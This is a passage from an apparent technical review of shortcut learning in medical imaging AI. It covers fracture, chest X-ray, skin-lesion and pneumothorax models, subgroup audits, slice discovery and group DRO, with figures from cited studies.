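The researchers then changed the test set, keeping all 207 fracture images and choosing a similar number of images without a fracture. When they chose the non-fracture images at random, the image model had an AUROC of 0.77. Matching patients on age and sex reduced it to 0.76, and matching on all five patient variables reduced it to 0.67. When they also matched on the process variables, the model could no longer distinguish fractures from non-fractures (AUROC 0.52, confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

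Badgeley and colleagues concluded that their model predicted fractures mainly through the matched variables. Their conclusion is convincing for this model, but the model was crude. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs and reduced the output to ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor for eight of those numbers. A fracture can be a thin line, so this procedure may have discarded most of the evidence of fracture before the model was trained to predict it.

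A second model in the same paper suggests the same. Gale and colleagues had trained it in Australia on more than twice as many images, with a much higher share of fractures. It first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched patients. The Australian data contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but a score this high is hard to explain by age, sex and a few details of care.

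Shortcuts of this kind also affect how a physician should use a model's score. If an image model has partly detected that a patient fell, a physician who adjusts the score for the fall counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent. This method had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. It ranked patients only slightly worse, but double counting can also make the predicted probabilities too extreme, which matters when a physician uses them to decide whether a patient needs another scan.

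### What matching can remove by mistake

Matching can lower the AUROC of a good model, even one that examines only bone. For example, staff might mark an order as a priority when a patient's leg looks short and turned outward. These signs are common with displaced fractures, which are also the easiest to see on an X-ray. A test set matched on priority would then contain many urgent patients without a fracture, some of whom have other damage to the hip. Hips with other damage are harder to distinguish from fractured hips than healthy hips are.

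Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, encountered this difficulty with chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate each patient's risk before the X-ray. Staff wrote these summaries before the current illness could influence them, which is an advantage over matching on priority. The summaries alone predicted fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of 0.745 and a collapsed lung with an AUROC of 0.712.

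Wang and colleagues then paired images that showed each finding with images that did not, matching them on this prior risk. The image model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and from 0.879 to 0.722 for a collapsed lung. The matching kept nearly all the positive images and mainly changed the negative ones, removing most low-risk patients, whose X-rays may be easy to recognize as normal.

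They also tried keeping every image and weighting it by the overall frequency of its label divided by that label's frequency among patients with the same prior risk. For example, if 10% of all patients have a finding, a patient who has it despite a prior risk of 2% gets a weight of 5, and one who has it with a prior risk of 40% gets a weight of 0.25. In the reweighted data, history no longer predicts the label. Performance fell less than with matching, and the fall was statistically significant for only 6 of 13 findings.

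The model may have used traces of the patient's history in the image, or the high-risk negatives may have been harder to classify. Wang and colleagues say their analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. For fluid in the lung tissue, the AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. Either way, the model was less reliable for patients in whom a physician would already suspect the problem, and may be more useful for catching cases nobody expects.

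### Do newer models still depend on the hospital or scanner?

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. The model converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and developers fit a small diagnostic classifier to these numbers.

The embeddings still contain a lot of information about where an image came from. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested 18 public models on 20,000 chest X-rays from 79 American sites. Simple classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer for 85.7% of images and the institution for 46.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 31.9% and 20.3%, respectively. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network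 could tell four public collections apart almost perfectly. In computed tomography, *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) found that all the models it tested performed close to chance on a retrieval task, and suggests that scanner and protocol can affect which scans look most alike more than disease does.

None of this proves that the diagnosis depends on the scanner. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site where a brain scan was taken can be detected even before a network is trained on medical data, so finding the site in an embedding is weak evidence of what the network learned. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends stronger evidence, such as images of the same tissue from different scanners.

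Pathologists can produce matched images by scanning one slide on several scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five foundation models on such images and found that the images generally clustered by scanner instead of by specimen. An added training step made the results more consistent across scanners. It also improved predictions about EGFR, a gene involved in some cancers, apparently because traces of the scanner had been interfering with them.

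Evidence on diagnosis at other hospitals is mixed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers for chest findings on images from Boston, using a simplified form of the embeddings. The AUROC fell by 0.077 at Stanford, 0.040 at the NIH and 0.151 on X-rays of Vietnamese children, but did not change significantly at a Spanish hospital or on another Vietnamese collection. Children's anatomy could explain much of the 0.151 drop.

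Performance can also vary between scanners without any shortcut. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that performance was 6% lower on Fujifilm X-rays than on the best manufacturer's, and 5% lower on outpatients. It attributes the Fujifilm result to wrong labels in some image files. For brain scans, *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports similar accuracy in most subgroups but gaps between manufacturers on two types of scan, probably because most of the training images came from Siemens machines. In both cases, the model may just be less accurate on unfamiliar images. A model using a shortcut would raise or lower its estimate of disease because of the scanner.

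Some multi-site results are reassuring. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies published from 2022 to 2025, reports mostly modest drops in performance on external data. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans, and from 0.95 to 0.91 for one that detected prostate cancer. A model for multiple sclerosis lesions had an external AUROC of 0.836 with ordinary training images and 0.933 when the developers added synthetic ones. In *Multi-institutional grading of Barrett's esophagus dysplasia without stain normalization* (2026), a model built on a pathology foundation model graded precancerous changes with AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.96 at four American institutions. Its accuracy ranged from 71% to 89%. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but three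 of the institutions supplied only 19 to 22 slides each, too few to rule out a substantial gap.

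## Experiments that change the image, the label or the training set

External validation and matching can both leave the cause of a drop in performance unclear. In an experiment, researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. If they add a mark to a photograph and the prediction changes, the mark caused the change.

Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are weaker evidence. *RoentMod*, a paper on a tool for editing chest X-rays, explains that most heat maps reflect how much the output would change if a pixel's value changed. They show where in the image a network is sensitive, but not what it detects there. In experiments with photographs of the back of the eye, *Mask of Truth* found that a heat map can highlight the correct region while the network may be using the wrong feature within it.

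### Ink beside a mole

Surgeons often outline a suspicious mole in violet ink before they remove it, so ink in a photograph can indicate that a physician found the mole suspicious. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports how this ink affected a melanoma detector approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

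| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same each time, so the ink must have caused the extra false alarms. The AUROC fell much less than the false alarms rose, probably because the ink raised the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike.

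In this experiment, every mole was marked with ink. In a clinic, physicians would mainly mark the moles that worry them, which are more often melanomas than the unmarked ones. Ink would then raise the scores of melanomas more often than those of benign moles, and the AUROC on the clinic's own photographs could even go up.

The paper suggests but does not establish that ink was more common in the training photographs of melanomas. Cropping also removed more than ink. The cropped photographs gave better results than the unmarked ones, so the surrounding skin or the size of the mole in the frame may matter too. Winkler, Sies and Fink ran a similar test by superimposing scale bars, the small rulers that show a mole's size. For four of the scale bars, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly cleared ranged from 0% to 43.9%.

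### X-rays without the lungs

Researchers can also hide the part of the image that contains the disease. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) did this with four collections of chest X-rays, including the public one that supplied most early COVID-19 detectors with their positive images. They covered the center of every image with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs because the image's shorter side was 360 pixels. They then trained a network to identify which collection each image came from.

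The network still distinguished every pair of collections with an AUROC of at least 0.928. Evening out the contrast and cropping the edges lowered the minimum AUROC only to 0.921. A COVID-19 detector with positive images from one collection and negative images from another could therefore have scored well without using the lungs. Three of the detectors that Maguolo and Nanni reviewed had published accuracies of 92% to 98%. Another team, which avoided the problem by collecting its own positive and negative images, had reported an AUROC of 0.80.

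Maguolo and Nanni then tried to make the test fairer by leaving one collection out of training, which reduced the problem but did not solve it. With the lungs still covered, they trained networks to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the others, then tested them on new COVID-19 images and the collection left out. A fair test should give an AUROC of about 0.5 when the lungs are hidden. When they also kept each contributing doctor's images together, the AUROC was 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on the collection left out. The 0.36 came from a collection of children's X-rays, which looked very different from the negative images used in training.

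Covering the lungs shows that the edges of an image are enough to identify its source, but it does not prove that a network relies on the edges when the lungs are visible. The marker swaps by DeGrave and colleagues are better evidence on that point because they left the lungs in view. A network can also pass a masking test while using a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, masking gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the accuracy of glaucoma detection gave no sign of them.

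### A bias built into the training data

Masking and marking test a network after it has been trained. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) instead biased the training data themselves to find out how a network picks up a bias. They worked with 1,296 patients who had acute respiratory failure, and trained networks to detect heart failure as a cause. In one version of the training data, heart failure coincided perfectly with the patient's sex. In another, the two were unrelated. Both versions had similar numbers of patients and similar shares with heart failure. The researchers tested both networks on the same 111 patients, among whom sex and heart failure were unrelated.

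The AUROC was 0.81 after training on the unbiased data and 0.66 after training on the biased data. The researchers repeated the experiment with pneumonia in two large public collections, where the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. Training on data biased by age or body mass index also lowered performance.

Having a pacemaker was the only attribute in the heart failure experiments that reflected a treatment. It produced no drop in performance, although a network could detect pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97. Only 9% of patients had one, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

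Jabbour and colleagues also tried to undo the bias. They trained a network on public chest X-rays and then trained it to detect pneumonia in their own patients, using data without the bias. Next, they trained only the last layer to detect heart failure, using the biased data. That layer could only recombine features that had been useful for other diagnoses, which limited how much it could rely on the bias. When the bias concerned age, this method raised the AUROC on unbiased test patients from 0.66 to 0.84. Retraining more of the network on the biased data made the results worse.

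The remedy looks promising, but with 111 test patients the confidence intervals were wide (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92). The remedy also needs a related diagnosis without the same bias, which may be hard to find for care-process features. If staff use portable machines for the sickest patients, for example, the machine will be associated with both pneumonia and heart failure. The perfect correlation was also stronger than the correlations in most hospital data. Zech and colleagues' experiment with different pneumonia rates at two hospitals gives a better idea of how the effect grows with the bias.

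### A label the image should not contain

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, trained a standard network to predict absurd labels from ordinary knee X-rays, namely whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. The images came from a large American study of osteoarthritis, and Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* gives their number as more than 25,000. Medical Independent (2025) quotes the paper's AUROCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans.

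An AUROC of 0.73 is close to the 0.75 that Zech and colleagues' NIH model achieved for pneumonia, so a moderate AUROC is not enough to show that a network has detected the disease in the image.

A network may predict whether someone avoids beans or beer indirectly, from other information in the knee X-ray. People who avoid beer may differ from others in sex, age, weight or the clinic they attended, and an X-ray can contain traces of all of these. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed between clinics, so a network that recognized the clinic from an X-ray could use it as a shortcut. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. The experiment does not separate these possible shortcuts, so it cannot show which of them would affect a real diagnosis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm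 reliability* quotes a warning from the paper that such effects are difficult to remove.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* adds that heat maps accompanied these predictions too. Software can draw a heat map for any network, even one that has detected nothing medical.

### More or less information about age

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) wanted to separate harmful use of an attribute from incidental traces of it. This is difficult for age, which leaves traces in an X-ray but also affects the risk of many diseases. They trained 125 networks on the same images to detect fluid around the lungs, and added a second output that predicted age. By changing the strength and sign of the training signal from this output, they could make the shared layers keep more information about age or discard it. They used 25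 settings, with five random starting points for each.

For each network, the researchers measured how well a simple predictor could recover age from its internal features, and how much its error rates varied with the patient's age. If the networks used age as a shortcut, those with more information about age should have had more uneven error rates.

The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.22 in the original data, where patients with fluid were about three years older on average. The researchers then dropped some patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, it was −0.12 and not statistically significant. The test responded to a known bias as it should. In a separate experiment on enlarged hearts, it also detected a shortcut related to race, and some networks with less information about race were fairer and no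 less accurate.

The comparison between data sets also shows why being able to recover an attribute from a network is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Among networks from which age could be recovered about equally well, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by about 47% per decade after training on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also applied the test to a skin-disease model that missed acne more often in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients without it, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the main cause, and suggested that a condition may look different in some groups or that the labels may be less accurate.

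The conclusion about acne is less secure than the one about chest X-rays. The correlation for acne was 0.18 (p = 0.07), not much lower than the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays. The p-value also depends on how many networks the researchers trained, so a similar correlation could become significant with more networks. The test does not measure how much damage a shortcut does, and it covers only attributes that someone has recorded. A hospital could in principle test for the scanner or the portable view instead of age, but Brown and colleagues tested only age and race.

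### Answering questions without the image

Vision-language models can answer written questions about images such as X-rays. This adds another possible shortcut, because the wording of the question may help predict the answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions about diagnosis. Most models still gave a diagnosis, often the correct one. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently declined to answer or chose "Unknown".

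In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. For the questions about findings, they kept the question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A model that read every X-ray correctly would keep all its answers when the correct answer stayed the same and change all of them when it was reversed.

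The table gives results for six systems, including one language model that never received an image. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
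|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding was unchanged as when it was different. The top three systems did use the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite answer. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, so that always answering "yes" would have scored 100%, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than any of these three.

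Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region in which radiologists had marked the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the top three systems' correct answers, compared with 9.6% to 15.3% when they covered a similar region elsewhere. Covering the marked region changed 72.1% of Gemma's correct answers on back-to-front X-rays but 21.0% on front-to-back ones, the usual view from a portable machine. The mix of findings differed between the views, which may explain part of the gap. A system may also keep its answer without using a shortcut, because signs of disease can extend beyond the marked region.

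On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The audit covered only models with downloadable weights, so its figures may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

Some systems also receive the radiologist's report, which records a clinician's conclusion much more directly than an order does. *ModaLens* (2026) keeps the report fixed, swaps the image and measures how much the answer changes. It notes that a report can be wrong or describe an earlier X-ray, and that a model forced to choose between answers cannot flag a disagreement between the report and the image. Following the report may be acceptable for a model that summarizes it, but not for one that is supposed to check it.

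### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

Clinicians cannot run these experiments at the bedside, but they might notice a shortcut if they saw a heat map. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw heat maps.

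Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so participants had a visible clue that something was wrong.

Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference between the biased model's results with and without heat maps was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heat maps may therefore have prevented some of the harm, but participants' accuracy still fell overall.

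The study used written cases, and each participant saw only three biased predictions. Staff who work with a model for months might learn to distrust it or come to rely on it more. The biases were also deliberate and strong, so the size of the loss may differ for models in ordinary use.

Later evidence on heat maps is not much more encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The study did not test whether heat maps expose a bias.

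The review also describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. They understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two other types of explanation. A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for the prediction to change, so it could reveal a shortcut directly, for example if adding ink to an image of a harmless mole changed the prediction to melanoma. But trusting an explanation more does not necessarily help people detect errors, and the experiment did not test whether clinicians would reject a biased prediction.

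## Subgroup audits for shortcuts that overall accuracy hides

Researchers can also look for a shortcut without altering any images. In a subgroup audit, they divide the test patients into groups and calculate the model's accuracy in each. A model that relies on traces of treatment, for example, may do well on patients who have already received treatment and badly on the rest.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

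A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Physicians often treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients staff had already diagnosed, and a model can classify these X-rays correctly by detecting the tube.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found signs of such a shortcut in a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, then found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test images. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive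 value was 90% with a drain and 60% without.

An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, but a treated one is usually much less dangerous, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed an alert. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case that nobody has labeled separately, and the overall score hides poor performance on one of them.

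Hidden stratification can occur without a shortcut. Gale and colleagues' hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. Untreated pneumothoraces might also be smaller than treated ones, so the gap in AUROC alone does not prove that the network used the drains.

### Changing the comparison patients

In 2020, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues published stronger evidence in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, including 1,652 that showed a pneumothorax, and recorded the size of the pneumothorax and any tubes in the chest. Two models trained on public data detected pneumothorax on one side with AUROCs of 0.704 and 0.765.

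Patients may have tubes whether or not they have a pneumothorax. Detecting tubes cannot help a model if everyone in a comparison has one or nobody does. The hardest test for a model that relies on tubes is distinguishing patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. Rueckel and colleagues found that the models could not tell these two groups apart at all. The better model's AUROC rose to 0.875 when the comparison was between patients with both a large pneumothorax and a tube and patients with neither.

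Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, followed this up with 3,062 of the X-rays. Tubes appeared in 74.9% of the images with a one-sided pneumothorax and 12.7% of those without a pneumothorax. Classifying these images only by whether a tube was present would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.81. The established models, trained on public data without markings of the pneumothorax, reached at most 0.778.

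Pneumothorax size is also an unlikely explanation, because about 40% of the pneumothoraces with a tube in the follow-up were less than 1 cm wide, compared with 41% of those without one. However, some comparison patients with tubes may have had a small remaining pneumothorax that the radiologists could not see on the X-ray.

The 2021 paper also tried to reduce the bias by outlining the pneumothorax in the training images so that the network would learn its location. An intermediate model, trained with outlines on fewer than half of the positive images, had an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with tubes and 0.601 for those without. The final model, trained with outlines on all of the positive images, had AUROCs of 0.892 and 0.831. It used a third fewer training images, but many came from different hospitals, so the outlines may not explain the whole improvement. Some of the bias remained,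 especially for the smallest pneumothoraces.

A commercial model did better still. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested software trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Its AUROC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 across 2,557 examinations and 0.986 among those without a drain. This is good evidence that the software could detect a pneumothorax without using a drain as a cue, though it doesn't rule out false alarms caused by drains. Most of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

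### How many untreated patients an audit needs

Seah and colleagues had only 65 ordinary pneumothoraces without a drain. A small group like this is often the limiting factor in an audit.

Suppose 80% of the pneumothoraces in a test set have chest drains, and a model detects 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Reporting only this figure hides that the model misses 40% of untreated patients.

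To estimate the 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² = 92 untreated pneumothoraces. One pneumothorax in five is untreated, so a test set with the usual mix must contain about 460 pneumothoraces. Narrowing the margin to 5 points raises these numbers to about 370 and 1,840. The auditor could instead search for untreated cases, but would then have to reweight the results to calculate the overall sensitivity.

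*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) illustrates the sample sizes available in practice. The study compared X-rays with CT scans, which show a pneumothorax more reliably. It began with 136 affected sides of the chest and excluded 22 that staff had drained between the two scans. With the remaining 114, an estimated sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, or slightly more because some patients contributed more than one pair of scans.

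### Choosing the groups

In the most controlled kind of audit, clinicians list the groups before they see any results, experts label the test images, and the auditor compares the model's performance in each group with a margin fixed in advance. In one such audit, Seah and colleagues had three thoracic radiologists label the findings and treated a difference in AUROC of more than 0.05 as clinically important. They also widened their confidence intervals because they were making eight comparisons. Without such a correction, an auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level will find about one apparent difference by chance, even if the model performs equally well in all of them.

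*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to identify relevant subsets when they build a test set, and notes that subset performance matters for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But a list of subsets covers only the groups that someone thought of, and a new treatment can make it out of date.

Reviewing errors can reveal groups that were not on the list, as it did with the drains. The reviewer looks for a common feature in the false alarms and missed cases, then labels that feature in the correct predictions too. This second step is essential because a feature that appears in most errors may also appear in most other images. The method takes less work than labeling every possible group, but a reviewer can easily overlook a rare one. Any pattern found this way needs confirmation on new patients.

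Software can do part of the searching. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the similarity of the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of images in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few errors. The same method failed to separate out metal implants on upper-limb X-rays, where they were about equally common in the two groups (29% and 26%).

Later methods, known as slice discovery, try to find groups that share a recognizable feature. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a network trained on images and text together, which makes their embeddings comparable. The method first computes an embedding of each test image, then groups images with similar content, true labels and predictions. Finally, it searches a collection of phrases for the one that best describes each group.

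Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks, each with a known weak group. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For weak groups caused by a correlation, the type that includes chest drains, a much simpler method did better on ordinary photographs. It sorted the images by whether the prediction was positive or negative and whether it was correct. The researchers warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security.

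In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted Domino to work without true labels, so that a hospital could use it on new patients. They applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model was about 90% accurate on most of the groups Domino found, but less than 60% accurate on some. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age and sex, had not revealed any group with accuracy that low.

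In skin photographs, their method found a group of 738 lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which the model was right only 5% of the time. This low accuracy is not as surprising as it seems, because the method groups images partly by the model's prediction and so can gather many false alarms into one group. Someone still has to look at the images to see whether they have anything else in common. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), the common feature was the view. Sample images from the weak group of ill patients were all frontal X-rays, and those from the weak group of healthy patients were all taken from the left side.

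### Training for the worst group

Once developers know which group a model performs poorly on, they can train a model to do better on that group. Standard training minimizes the average penalty over all patients. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the average penalty in whichever group has the highest average.

Suppose that 80% of pneumothoraces have drains. One model has an average penalty of 0.10 on those with drains and 0.90 on those without, and a second model has average penalties of 0.25 and 0.50. Standard training minimizes the overall average penalty, so it favors the first model, which averages 0.26 compared with 0.30 for the second. Group DRO minimizes the penalty on the worst group, so it favors the second model, whose worst group averages 0.50 instead of 0.90.

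Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for when these labels don't exist. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the images within each class by the network's internal features, and then trains a second network by group DRO, using the clusters as groups. The table gives results for three of their four data sets, as AUROCs for skin lesions and accuracies for the others.

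| Task | Weak group | Weak group, standard | Weak group, GEORGE | Overall, standard | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | Birds on the unusual background | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Blond hair or not | Blond men | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Malignant or benign skin lesions | Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

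For birds and faces, accuracy for the weak group rose about 13 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell one or two points. But the clusters were imperfect. With the true groups for the faces, group DRO raised accuracy for blond men to 89.3%.

On skin lesions, the only medical task, GEORGE did not improve performance on the weak group, and overall AUROC fell by 0.030. Nearly half of the benign photographs contained a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE also did not improve performance on benign lesions without a patch (0.922 before and 0.912 after). Judging by these figures, most of the overall loss came from the photographs with a patch, which the standard network had separated from malignant lesions almost perfectly. The second network may have relied less on the patches without getting better at the difficult cases.

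Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that a model neglects because they are rare from groups that are inherently hard to classify. Group DRO can help with the neglect, but no training method can remove the inherent difficulty. Lesions that needed a biopsy were hard for clinicians too. The clustering was still useful as an audit, because in 70% of runs it separated most of these lesions from the others without any information about biopsies.

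Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tried a different correction. They built a training set in which 75% of the pneumothoraces had drains and most of the other images did not. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.995 when distinguishing pneumothoraces with drains from other images without drains, but only 0.23 when distinguishing pneumothoraces without drains from other images with drains. This contrast may be unusually large because another network supplied the drain labels and the researchers kept only the images on which it was most certain, which probably favored conspicuous drains.

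Their correction adjusts the scores as if pneumothorax were equally common with and without a drain. Suppose that 75% of images with a drain and 25% of those without one show a pneumothorax. A score of 75% for an image with a drain then becomes 50%, and so does a score of 25% for an image without one, because both scores reflect only whether a drain is present. After a correction of this kind, the AUROC was 0.73 in both comparisons. Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data, an established remedy, gave a lower combined score (0.56 compared with 0.73).

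The network had evidently learned something about pneumothorax besides the drain. But the correction lowered the AUROC in the easy comparison from 0.995 to 0.73, and it works only if the software knows whether each new patient has a drain. The adjusted score also no longer matches the patient's actual risk in a hospital where pneumothorax is more common among patients with drains.

### Auditing by treatment and by demographic group

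Many audits compare patients by sex, race or age. These comparisons can show that a model performs worse for some groups, but they can easily miss a shortcut based on treatment. In the Munich X-rays, a rule based only on the presence of tubes would have an AUROC of about 0.81 for both women and men if they received tubes equally often. A sepsis model that relied on lactate orders could pass a fairness audit in the same way.

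Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, ran both kinds of audit on six models trained on X-rays and their written reports. Performance generally differed little by sex or race, apart from unstable results for the few Asian patients, but differed more by age. Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better when a drain was present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another set of X-rays, so its performance had little room to drop when there was no drain.

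A model's performance can also differ between demographic groups for other reasons. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 audit of mammography models, analyzed several overlapping characteristics together. Distorted breast tissue was still associated with missed abnormalities after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age, but race was not significantly associated with missed abnormalities.

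An audit by treatment status needs reliable treatment labels, and these are scarce. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built on one of the six models. Its AUROC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without, a small gap. But the drain labels for images without a pneumothorax came from software, which detected drains in 46% of them, compared with 12.7% in the Munich X-rays. The researchers inspected five images and found that the software had missed a drain in three. Because many labels are likely wrong, it is unclear which patients the two AUROCs compare.

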